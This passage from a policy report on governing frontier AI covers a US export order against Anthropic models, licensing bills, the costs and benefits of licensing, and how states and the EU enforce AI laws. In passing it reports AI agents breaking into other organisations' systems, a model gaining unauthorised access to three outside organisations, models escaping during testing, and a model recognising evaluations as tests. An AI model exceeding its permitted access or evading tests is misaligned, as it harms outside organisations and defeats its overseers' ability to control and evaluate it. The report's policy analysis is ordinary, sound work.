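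Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes a post Lutnick wrote afterwards, which said officials had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5". Two weeks later, the White House insisted that companies alone decide on releases, which is hard to reconcile with Lutnick's post.

### Whether using a model is an export

The order's legal basis is doubtful. Export law plainly covers sending controlled technology abroad, and sharing it with a foreigner in the United States can also count as an export. But a Fable user sends a question over the internet and gets an answer without seeing the model's weights or code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it a "considerable stretch" to treat this as releasing the technology.

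The department's past advice supports the same conclusion. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that companies have relied on for the view that remote use of software is not an export. Congress is also considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that many legislators think it lacks that power now. One of the two provisions in the letter concerns military intelligence in particular countries, such as China and Russia, yet the order applied to all foreigners.

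The government could answer that access can amount to a transfer, because a rival with enough access could distil the model. But under export rules, the possibility of access to technology generally doesn't count as a release, so the government would have to overcome the department's earlier position. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June to overturn the order. The department lifted the controls a week later, which probably made a ruling less urgent.

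The order also raises procedural concerns. The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary licence applications, but Kessler said that letters like this one don't need their agreement. He denied that a phone call from Amazon's chief executive had prompted the order, and said it was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks. The published record doesn't include that evaluation. A letter to one company is useful in an emergency because a general rule could take months to write, but competitors can't tell what would lead to the same order against them.

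Kessler told the hearing that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". That makes the voluntary testing scheme in Executive Order 14409 harder to refuse. Some European lawmakers also reacted, calling the American power a "kill switch" and a reason for Europe to develop its own AI.

A published rule would be more predictable, but the government has abandoned the one it had. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have controlled exports of the weights of some advanced models, but the Trump administration never enforced it. In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally rescinded it. The same document requires licences for chip exports to overseas data centres that rent large amounts of computing to companies from China and certain other countries. Officials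 can use that requirement to limit who trains a powerful model abroad, but not to control when an American laboratory releases one.

### Who can refuse, and how quickly

Of the arrangements here, only China's filing requirement and the American export order have kept a general-purpose model from the public, and neither applied a published test for catastrophic risk. Proposals to license frontier developers would have to include such a test. In the table, "no" means that nobody can refuse permission before sale or release, though officials may still act later.

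| System | Can anyone refuse? | Ground for refusal | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| China: registration of apps that use an approved model | No substantive review | None | Short local procedure |
| China: algorithm filing | Yes, the CAC | On paper, incomplete documents | 30 working days |
| China: filing of public generative AI services | Yes, the CAC | Failure to meet content and security requirements | Often several months; no published deadline |
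| EU: most listed high-risk uses, from December 2027 | No | None; the developer declares conformity | As fast as the developer can finish |
| EU: systems that need a notified body | Yes, the notified body | Failure to meet the Act's requirements | No general deadline in the Act |
| EU: general-purpose models | No | None | No waiting period |
| Vietnam: high-risk systems on the certification list | Yes, the testing body | Failure to meet technical requirements | Depends on the testing body |
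| US: AI medical devices | Yes, the FDA | Not equivalent to an existing device, or not shown to be safe and effective | Target of 90 to 320 days, depending on the route |
| US: export order for a particular model | Yes, the Commerce Department | National security, with no published threshold | Immediate; 18 days until the department lifted the 2026 order |

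## Arguments for and against licensing AI developers

A licence for frontier AI could cover the company, a training run or the release of a finished model. Licensing the company works like chartering a bank. Officials check its security, staff and testing programme, then supervise it for as long as it trains models. This covers models the company uses only internally, but officials learn little from it about any one model.

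A licence to train a model is like a building permit, in that officials decide before the model exists. Refusing the licence prevents a dangerous model from being created, so nobody can steal it or misuse it inside the company. But officials can't test the model yet, so they have to judge the company by the computing power it plans to use, its safeguards and how its earlier models turned out. A licence to release a model is like the approval of a new medicine, in that officials can test the finished product, though by then employees may have used it for months.

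A power to block a model is weaker than a licensing requirement because the model goes on sale unless officials object. Under licensing, it stays off the market until they approve it. An overworked agency therefore delays models under licensing, but lets them through unexamined if it can only block them. Licensing also puts the burden of proof on the applicant, who has to show that a model is safe enough. To block a model, the agency has to show that it is dangerous.

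Under American law from 1938 to 1962, a company could sell a new drug 60 days after applying to the FDA unless the agency objected. In 1960 an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, received an application for the sedative thalidomide. She thought the evidence of safety was poor and kept asking for more, which restarted the 60 days each time. Her main worry became nerve damage, and she did not know that the drug caused severe birth defects. It harmed about 10,000 children worldwide, few of them in the United States. In 1962 Congress required FDA approval for every new drug, so that keeping an unsafe drug off the market no longer depended on a reviewer objecting in time.

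### The first licensing proposals

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, brought licensing to wide attention on 16 May 2023, when he proposed to a Senate subcommittee an agency that "licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and can take the licence away. He also suggested safety standards and independent audits.

Two months later, Anderljung, Barnhart, Korinek and colleagues (2023) made a fuller case for the idea in *Frontier AI Regulation*. They argued that dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, that developers struggle to prevent misuse of deployed models, and that capabilities spread quickly. They proposed safety standards, registration and reporting, and enforcement, possibly including licences. Several of them worked for leading AI developers.

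In September 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a framework for legislation that would have required AI companies to register with an independent oversight body. To get a licence, they would have needed programmes for risk management, testing before deployment, data governance and incident reporting. The licence was mainly for the company, and it would have covered many companies, because it applied to "sophisticated" general-purpose models such as GPT-4 and to models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. Outside estimates put GPT-4's training at about 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the threshold that California later adopted.

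Both the senators and Altman later retreated from licensing. The U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), which the two senators introduced, would make developers take part in a federal testing programme before selling an advanced model. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) calls this an approval framework, but developers would only have to take part in the tests, not pass them. The programme is meant to give Congress data for later decisions. Officials would then send Congress a plan that recommends "licensing requirements" and other rules based on the test results. Altman told senators in May 2025 that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous" for America's lead in AI.

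### The proposals of late 2026

Licensing returned to the policy debate after AI agents broke into other companies' systems over the summer. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills that would each set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

Hashim and colleagues call only one of the three, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, a full licensing regime. Schiff introduced it on 3 December (Targeted News Service). Developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model, and independent verification organisations would evaluate the models. Schiff had argued in September, in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), that Congress let social media companies regulate themselves and should not repeat the mistake. Hashim and colleagues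 think the bill would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does, though the public record does not show a standing approval requirement.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use and before release. The draft therefore covers the months when only employees have a model. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. It is the only bipartisan bill of the three, as Maloy is a Republican. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), she argues that companies should be able to show that "they've done their homework" before wide use. Her argument is similar to the reasoning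 behind a licence, although the draft seems to leave it to the Secretary to stop a model.

The draft would also let CAISI make companies keep to limits on "the rate of growth in capabilities" and maintain human oversight of development. Hashim and colleagues believe CAISI could use this power to ban fully automated AI research. They object mainly to the timetable, which would give the Secretary emergency powers almost at once but delay most of the other measures until 18 months after the bill became law. If Congress passed it in June 2027, those measures would begin in December 2028.

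Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act relies on independent verification organisations and sets no binding federal safety standards. The government could still block a dangerous model, but companies would know less in advance about what counts as dangerous. The Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* describes the original version, which centred on independent audits and transparency reports. The original's Republican co-sponsor, Jay Obernolte, has not formally joined the new bill.

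Senator Bernie Sanders's Ban Superintelligence Act would intervene earliest, by requiring developers to get permission before training a model. *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) reports that the bill would permanently ban artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and create a Cabinet-level department to police the industry. Officials can't test a model before it exists, so they would have to predict which training runs might produce such a system, probably based on computing power and trends from earlier models.

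In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's Dario Amodei outlined a plan to require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside laboratories, and to let the government block risky training. A developer would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

| Proposal | Stage | Who examines the model | Power |
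|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Release | Independent verification organisations | Licence |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Internal use and release | Government evaluators inside the company | Binding standards and a power to block |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Dangerous models | Independent verification organisations | Power to block, without binding federal standards |
| Ban Superintelligence Act | Training | A new federal department | Permission to train, and a permanent ban on superintelligence |
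| Amodei's plan | Training and internal use | Outside testers and resident evaluators | Power to block risky training, and a waiting period |

Anthropic had also circulated a draft bill in October that would give the government a much narrower power. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Evaluators, whom the laboratories might pay, would report such a risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finishing their assessment.

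Requiring a risk to be "imminent" is a reasonable test for an emergency order but a poor one for deciding whether to release a model. A model that could help someone make a pathogen might pose no imminent risk at launch because nobody has yet tried to make one with it. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that Anthropic's draft bill might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model. Anthropic had an obvious interest in a high threshold because it had spent 18 days under the export order in June. Amodei's November plan appears to go further than the company's draft, since it covers training.

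The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in July, would work with any of these proposals and would not require anyone to get permission to launch a model. Developers of the most powerful systems would have to be able to throttle, suspend or shut them down (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown in certain emergencies (Roll Call, *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*, 2026).

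### Some harms cannot be undone

The case for licensing rests on four premises, and it fails if any of them is badly wrong. The first is that fines, lawsuits and other later remedies can't reverse some of the harms AI could cause, such as the release of an engineered virus or the spread of model weights that thousands of people have copied.

Most AI harms are different. A developer can restrict a model on its own servers within hours, so regulators may need only the power to order a shutdown. The premise therefore supports requiring a licence to publish weights much more strongly than requiring one to offer a chatbot to customers. It also gives some support to controls on internal use, since a model may do lasting damage before release.

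Opponents of licensing can also base their best reply here on open weights. Chinese developers already publish capable models, and refusing a licence to an American model would not remove those from anyone's computer. If a foreign model that can do the same things is free to download, the refusal mostly hurts the American model's users, especially researchers and small companies that can't afford to train their own.

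A licensing agency could consider how much a model adds to what people can already get. It would have little reason to refuse a model that matched existing open ones, and much more reason to delay the first model with a new ability to attack computer networks. A few months' delay would give software companies time to fix the flaws that the model could find, though the delay would become less useful as other developers caught up. Anthropic restricted Mythos to selected partners in April to give companies this time.

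### Tests can identify dangerous models

A licensing agency needs a test to decide which models to approve. Government testers can already find some dangerous abilities, but finding none is much weaker evidence of safety than finding one is of danger.

The bigger problem is that nobody has agreed how much risk is acceptable. The original text of *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026) refers to "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", and somebody would have to decide what those levels are. Without a standard, an agency could refuse one company a license and approve its competitor on the same evidence, and companies could not predict its decisions or plan for them.

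*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes a common hazard scale covering weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, with required safeguards for each level. Federal agencies responsible for standards and security would write the scale with the national laboratories and publish it within six months. They would model it on the Energy Department's categories for nuclear hazards and the levels that laboratories use for handling pathogens.

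The comparison with nuclear facilities is of limited help because AI models are harder to classify by danger. Officials can classify a nuclear facility largely by measuring how much radioactive material it holds, but the abilities an AI model shows depend partly on how hard the testers try and what tools they connect. Two competent teams using the same scale could therefore place the same model on different levels.

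Still, a licence can be limited or conditional. When the evidence is mixed, an agency could approve a model for a few hundred known customers, require monitoring and decide on wider release later. It could also start with fairly concrete conditions, such as protecting the weights from theft. Waiting for a complete standard before passing any law would leave companies to decide for themselves. In a coalition letter, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) objected to this and asked the Senate to let the government, "not AI companies", set mandatory safety standards.

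### Officials can judge the results

Even a good test needs competent people to interpret the results, and CAISI's small budget would not pay for many of them. An agency with too few experts may take months to review a harmless update, or simply accept the company's explanation.

Fees could pay for more staff. Drug companies pay the FDA more than $4 million to review an application with clinical data. If AI developers submitted 25 models a year at $4 million each, the agency would receive $100 million, ten times CAISI's present budget. Resident evaluators would also save time, since they would know a model before the application arrived. A legal deadline would protect companies from indefinite review, but if a model could go on sale when the deadline passed without a decision, the regulator would again have only a power to block.

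Even a well-funded agency could be subject to regulatory capture, the tendency to favour the industry it regulates, often because it depends on that industry for information and future jobs. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had applied the term to Amodei's November plan. Licensing invites this suspicion because a large company can employ fifty people to fill in applications and a start-up can't.

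Licensing can keep new companies out of a market, as it did in American aviation. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled which airlines could fly which routes, received 79 applications from companies wanting to enter scheduled domestic service between 1950 and 1974 and granted none. Congress deregulated the industry in 1978 and later abolished the board. But the board's role was to decide whether the market needed another airline. A separate agency certified aircraft as safe, and it continued to do so after deregulation. An AI licensing law should therefore forbid officials from considering whether the market needs another model, and it should exempt small developers unless their models are dangerous.

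Regulatory capture can also produce weak rules, because established developers might gain more from a regulator that rarely intervenes than from one that is hard on newcomers. A company that wanted to keep out competitors would ask for expensive licences, whereas Anthropic's October draft would have made blocking harder for everyone. Publishing the reasons for each approval and refusal would help outsiders notice either kind of favouritism.

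### Delay costs less than the harm it prevents

When licensing holds back a useful model, it also harms people, though they are hard to identify. A patient may wait longer for a diagnosis, or a hospital may go without a tool that would have found a flaw in its network. Supporters of licensing have to show that it prevents more harm than it causes.

Foreign competition makes it harder to show that licensing would prevent harm. According to CSIS, the Trump administration has concentrated on ensuring that the United States wins the AI race, particularly against China. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that the White House has warned that heavy regulation could slow innovation and weaken American companies against Chinese ones. If a Chinese laboratory matched an American model's capability a month later with fewer safeguards, a licence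 might have delayed the safer model without preventing any harm.

How much licensing would help foreign rivals depends on what the law delays. A company can continue its research while officials review a finished model, so in a 30-day review it loses a month of sales but little of its technical lead. Foreign companies selling in the United States would need the same licence, and China already reviews public chatbots before release. Limits on training or internal use, however, slow the research itself. If a company built a much stronger model twice a year, Amodei's waiting period could total 120 to 180 days a year, although work that did not need the new model could continue. The objection about foreign rivals is therefore weak against the MONITOR Act but much more serious against the SAFE draft's limits on growth or Amodei's plan, unless other countries accept similar limits.

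### What the mistakes cost

An invented example shows how these premises interact. Suppose developers submit 200 models, of which 10 are dangerous. The agency's test catches 80 percent of the dangerous models and wrongly flags 10 percent of the safe ones:

- 10 × 0.8 = 8 dangerous models stopped, and 2 missed
- 190 × 0.1 = 19 safe models held back

The agency refuses 27 models, of which only 8 (about 30 percent) are dangerous. A critic who said that most refusals are mistakes and a supporter who said that the agency stops most of the danger would both be right.

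Which matters more depends on the cost of each error. Let H be the average harm that a dangerous model would cause if released, and D the average loss from holding back a safe one. The gain from licensing is:

8H − 19D

This is positive when H is more than about 2.4 times D. The two missed models do not affect the sum because they reach the market with or without a licence. They would matter if customers took a licence as proof of safety and became careless.

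The formula leaves out the cost of delaying all 200 models while their developers wait for a decision. The last column of the table adds $5 million per model for this delay, or $1 billion in total.

| Harm from each dangerous model | Loss from each safe model held back | Gain before waiting costs | Gain after waiting costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $50 million | $7.05 billion | $6.05 billion |
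| $100 million | $50 million | −$0.15 billion | −$1.15 billion |
| $100 million | $10 million | $0.61 billion | −$0.39 billion |

In the last row, licensing is worthwhile only if the ordinary wait is not counted. This is a good reason to require licenses for only a few models. If only one of the 200 models were dangerous, the test would on average stop 0.8 dangerous models and hold back 19.9 safe ones. H would then have to be about 25 times D for licensing to be worthwhile, even before counting the ordinary wait.

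Foreign rivals can also reduce the gain from licensing. If half the harm would happen anyway because someone abroad releases a similar model, the gain in the first row falls from $6.05 billion to $2.05 billion, though licensing still pays.

The agency can reduce one kind of error by accepting more of the other. If it ran a second, equally accurate test and refused only the models that failed both, it would stop 6.4 dangerous models on average and hold back 1.9 safe ones. Refusing every model that failed either test would stop 9.6 dangerous models and hold back about 36 safe ones. These figures assume that the two tests' errors are independent, which is doubtful when a model can recognise both as tests.

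H is the hardest number to estimate. A model with a 1 percent chance of causing $1 trillion in damage has an expected harm of $10 billion, enough to justify almost any delay in the table. Nobody knows whether the chance is 1 percent or one in a million, and at one in a million the expected harm is only $1 million. People who disagree about licensing often disagree about this number, which the bills can't resolve.

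### Drugs, aircraft and reactors

Older licensing systems provide evidence on delay and safety. The harm from delay is fairly well documented for drugs. In a 1973 study, the economist Sam Peltzman found that the number of new drugs reaching the American market fell by more than half after the 1962 law, with little sign that the remaining drugs were better. His critics replied that the decline had begun before 1962 and had also occurred in other countries.

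Later changes at the FDA provide a cleaner test. In 1992 Congress let the agency charge companies fees in return for faster decisions. *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (Philipson, Berndt and colleagues, 2008) estimated that the quicker access saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. Even on its most pessimistic assumptions, people lost about 56,000 years of life to drugs that the FDA later withdrew as unsafe. So slow reviews had been causing considerable harm, and spending more on reviewers reduced it.

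The deadlines that came with the fees may have made drug approvals less safe. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008) found in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* that drugs approved just before a deadline were several times as likely as others to later leave the market for safety reasons. The FDA disputed the analysis. If the finding is right, a regulator with a 30-day or 45-day limit on reviewing AI models would need enough staff to finish its reviews on time, or it would approve doubtful models just before the deadline.

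Aircraft licensing has a better reputation, and it resembles a combination of the AI proposals. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) separately approves the design of an aircraft, the factory that builds it, each finished aircraft and the airline that flies it. Certifying a new type can take five to nine years. Barnett and Reig Torra (2024) calculated that the worldwide risk of dying on a commercial flight fell from one in 350,000 boardings in 1968–1977 to one in 13.7 million in 2018–2022. Better engines, navigation and training also contributed, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from certification.

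The FAA's certification system also failed in a way that AI officials could easily repeat. The FAA had let Boeing's own employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX, and Boeing did not fully explain to the agency a new flight-control system that could push the aircraft's nose down. Two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. The licence did not prevent them, because the officials who issued it depended on Boeing to tell them what was new. Government evaluators stationed at AI companies would depend less on the developer, but only if they could choose what to inspect.

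The FAA was late to ground the 737 MAX, but the grounding worked. The agency acted three days after the second crash, when China and the EU had already grounded the aircraft, and kept it out of service for 20 months. An AI regulator would need a similar power to suspend models it had already approved.

Nuclear power shows how licensing can cause long delays when a regulator considers the danger of approving an unsafe design but not the harm of delaying a safe one. NuScale waited about six years, until January 2023, for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to certify its small reactor design. An AI model would become obsolete well before a review of that length ended. Long reviews are only part of the reason reactors are scarce in the United States, where construction costs are also very high. NuScale's first planned plant was cancelled over costs ten months after the certification.

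Nuclear power has a much better safety record than coal, which it might have replaced. Our World in Data estimates that nuclear power causes about 0.03 deaths per terawatt-hour of electricity, including deaths from the accidents at Chernobyl and Fukushima, while coal causes about 25, mostly through air pollution. When slow reactor reviews kept coal plants running, people died from the pollution, but no one blamed the reactor regulator. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to decide on new reactors within 18 months.

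An AI licensing agency would be tempted to refuse or delay too many models. Approving one dangerous model would draw wide press coverage, while holding back many useful ones would attract little notice outside the companies that made them. A licensing law could correct for this by requiring the agency to publish how long each decision took and to retest refused models every few months to see whether the danger was real.

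## Who enforces the rules, and with what powers

Neither the United States nor the EU requires frontier developers to hold a licence, so officials mostly have to act after a company breaches its duties. The three state laws and the EU AI Act impose broadly similar duties but give officials very different powers.

Suppose a developer has promised to test every model for help with biological weapons, and officials suspect that it skipped the test for its latest release. They need the power to demand the test records. If they fear someone will delete them, they may also need the power to enter the company's offices without warning. Once they have proof, they could order the company to run the test, fine it, or take the model off the market until it complies, though a fine alone would leave the untested model on sale.

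### Which authority holds which power

| Power | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Illinois AISMA, from 1 January 2027 | EU AI Act, for general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main authorities | Attorney general; Office of Emergency Services | Attorney general; an office in the Department of Financial Services | Attorney general; emergency management agency | The European Commission, through its AI Office |
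| Demand documents | Attorney general's general powers only | Attorney general's general powers; the office can add reporting duties by regulation | Attorney general's general powers; redacted audit reports | Yes |
| Test the model | No | No | No | Yes |
| Enter premises | No express power | No express power | No express power | No express power |
| Order corrections | Not under the Act | Not under the Act | Not under the Act | Yes |
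| Fine | Up to $1 million per violation, through a court | Up to $1 million, then $3 million per later violation, through a court | Same as New York | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher |
| Restrict or withdraw a model | No | No | No | Yes |

In all three states, the attorney general has to sue to obtain the main penalties, and the amount depends on how serious the violation was. The state agencies that receive the reports have much weaker powers. Under the texts from the New York State Senate and the Illinois General Assembly, the agencies can, after a hearing, charge a company $1,000 for each day it fails to file its disclosure statement, or $365,000 for a full year.

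New York's office can also write regulations, so the state could tighten its rules without passing another law. The office may consider requiring developers to submit their safety frameworks or to report more information after an incident.

The EU AI Office can commission independent evaluations with access to a model's source code, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains. A company that refuses a request for information can be fined even if it has broken no other rule, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

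The main power the AI Office lacks is express authority to enter a developer's offices, which the Commission has under the Digital Services Act. Evaluators can test a model from anywhere, but a surprise visit might be the only way to find emails or test logs that a company wants to hide.

National authorities supervise most of the AI systems that the AI Office doesn't, such as hiring software, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

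### What the fines amount to

A $1 million fine is 0.2 percent of the annual revenue of a company that earns $500 million, the point at which the state laws' heavier duties begin. The EU's 3 percent ceiling would be $15 million for the same company. The gap widens quickly for larger companies:

| Annual revenue | $1 million fine as a share of revenue | $3 million fine as a share of revenue | 3% of revenue |
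|---|---|---|---|
| $500 million | 0.2% | 0.6% | $15 million |
| $50 billion | 0.002% | 0.006% | $1.5 billion |
| $400 billion | 0.00025% | 0.00075% | $12 billion |

A company with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million about every ten and a half minutes, and 3 percent of its annual revenue in about 11 days.

The EU caps fines at €15 million or 3 percent of revenue, whichever is higher, so the maximum fine is a larger share of revenue for small developers. For a company with €100 million in revenue, it is 15 percent.

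Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that New York's legislators first set maximum fines of $10 million and $30 million, then cut them to match California's more closely. Even $30 million is only 0.06 percent of $50 billion. When Illinois's governor signed the state's law, Attorney General Kwame Raoul conceded that "one could argue that $3 million is not enough", according to Fisher Phillips' *Strict AI Safety Rules Coming to Illinois*.

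### What deters a large company

Suppose that finishing a safety test would delay a launch and cost a developer $100 million in profit. If the company cares only about money, it will finish the test only when the expected fine is larger:

chance of being caught and fined × size of the fine > $100 million

A $1 million fine can't meet this condition even if the company is certain to be caught, but a $1.5 billion fine meets it once the chance of being caught exceeds about 7 percent.

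The condition depends on the fines regulators actually impose, which are often well below the maximum. In 2023 Ireland's data-protection authority fined Meta a record €1.2 billion under the EU's privacy law. That was about 1 percent of Meta's annual revenue, and the law allowed up to 4 percent.

The states' fines could also be larger than they look, because the limits apply to each violation. California's SB 53 doesn't specify how to count violations. If a company broke its framework every day for 100 days, a judge might count one violation or 100, making the maximum fine $1 million or $100 million.

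The way violations are counted can greatly affect the total penalty. California's older consumer laws allow only $2,500 per violation, but in 2022 an appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants. The total was that high because the company had sent out so many misleading messages. A developer that misled millions of users about safety might therefore face larger penalties under those laws than under SB 53.

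Another approach is a fine that grows until the company fixes the problem. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner proposed penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day. At the full daily rate, the fine for a single continuing violation would match the $3 million maximum in New York and Illinois after 12 days and reach about $91 million after a year.

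Losing a market can cost a company more than any of these fines. If a company with $50 billion in annual revenue earned a fifth of it in the EU, each month off the European market would cost it more than $800 million in sales. But ordering a model off the market also hurts the hospitals and businesses that rely on it, so a developer may reasonably guess that officials will hesitate to do it. Large fines are useful partly because they punish the company without cutting off its customers.

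### Enforcement so far

New York and Illinois can't have penalised anyone yet, since their laws take effect in January. The main public steps in California and the EU are these:

| Date | Step | Law | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | The Commission opened an investigation of X over sexualised images made with its Grok tool | Digital Services Act | Formal investigation |
| August 2026 | The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to AI developers | EU AI Act | Preliminary step |
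| September 2026 | California's attorney general served a subpoena on OpenAI | Attorney general's investigative powers | Followed by a lawsuit |
| October 2026 | The Commission disclosed requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about their agents' attacks on other organisations | EU AI Act | No fine or recall announced with the requests |
| November 2026 | California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack | Unfair competition and public nuisance laws, cited on the complaint's title page | Before the court |

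In its lawsuit, California seeks an injunction as well as penalties, so a court could order OpenAI to change its practices. SB 53's penalty clause authorizes only monetary penalties, which may help explain why older laws are so prominent in the case.

In the EU, formal enforcement followed a year of what the European Commission calls technical compliance dialogues. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers in the EU, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent these requests on 24 August, three weeks after its powers began. Developers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about their additional duties.

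The EU had sent requests for information to more than 30 companies by 1 September. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) calls them a preliminary step to a possible formal investigation. The Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, told Euractiv (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*) that the requests concerned cybersecurity, safety and copyright, but did not name the companies.

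Ten days later a Commission spokesman told developers to "get their house in order". He added that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall a model in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

In October Virkkunen disclosed that the AI Office had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, which may have been part of the August batch. The office sent them because it found the documents that the two companies had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which cites Euronews. One request concerns OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face, and the other concerns an Anthropic model that gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

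The companies may have a defence. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the AI Act covers models that escape during testing. If the Act doesn't, the AI Office's strongest powers would not apply to one of the most serious kinds of incident so far.

A decision could take a long time. The Commission needed two years to fine X under the Digital Services Act, and an AI developer might replace a model several times in that period. An order to restrict a model has to come much faster than that to be useful.

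### Staff and money

In the months before its powers began, the AI Office had 140 staff, 40 of whom worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit that evaluates models had 36 people in July. That is about one person for each company that received requests.

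The AI Office can hire outside evaluators, and it has appointed a lead scientific adviser to help with testing. It has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, which can help a small staff find problems they would otherwise miss.

New York and Illinois will make large developers pay the cost of administering their AI laws. If a state hired 30 specialists at $200,000 each, this would cost $6 million a year. Split equally among eight developers, that is $750,000 each, or 0.15 percent of revenue for a company with $500 million in annual revenue. A company can't stop paying the state because it dislikes the state's decisions, the way it could drop a strict auditor.

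SB 53 includes no such charge, so California's enforcement depends on the state budget. The law also sends incident reports to an emergency agency, whereas New York has chosen a department that has long supervised banks and insurers. That department has the better background for reading a company's internal records, though neither agency had specialised in AI.

### Federal attempts to override state laws

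Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law prevails over a conflicting state law. Congress can also stop states from regulating a subject at all. A president can't repeal a state's law by executive order, so President Trump has used less direct methods.

Executive Order 14365, signed on 11 December 2025, created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also outlined limits on federal funding for states with "onerous" AI laws, as CSIS explains. In August 2026, KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026) said it was still unclear whether the federal government would use the order against the three frontier laws.

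Companies can sue too. xAI challenged Colorado's original AI Act, which led a court to block enforcement of the law before the legislature replaced it. The company also sued over California's training-data law.

A developer might challenge SB 53's requirement to publish a safety framework under the right to free speech, which includes a right not to speak. In 2024 a federal appeals court relied on that right to block parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they handled categories such as hate speech and disinformation. The argument seems weaker against SB 53, because describing a company's own tests is closer to an ordinary factual disclosure than taking a position on what counts as hate speech.

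A company could also challenge a state law by arguing that it regulates business done elsewhere. The Supreme Court made that argument harder to win in 2023, when it upheld a California law against selling pork from pigs kept in cramped conditions, even though farmers in other states raised nearly all of the pigs.

All three state laws let officials accept a federal incident-reporting standard in place of the state's own if it is at least as strict. Illinois will do so only if the federal rules also require comparable audits. SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with the federal government, so federal agencies could create exceptions through the terms of their AI contracts.

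Congress has considered several ways to override the states. In 2025 it dropped a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation. The Great American AI Act, a June 2026 draft, would have imposed a three-year freeze. If such a freeze began in January 2027 and covered existing laws, Illinois could not require its first audits until 2030.

In September, Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would override state AI laws, according to a Reuters report relayed in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). In return, the bill would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks and would let the government block some unsafe models. The negotiators, who included Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar, had not published a text.

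Other later bills would set a federal minimum and leave stricter state laws in force. If Congress required incident reports within 72 hours, for example, Illinois could still require them within 24 hours, which full pre-emption would prevent.

### One national rule or state experiments

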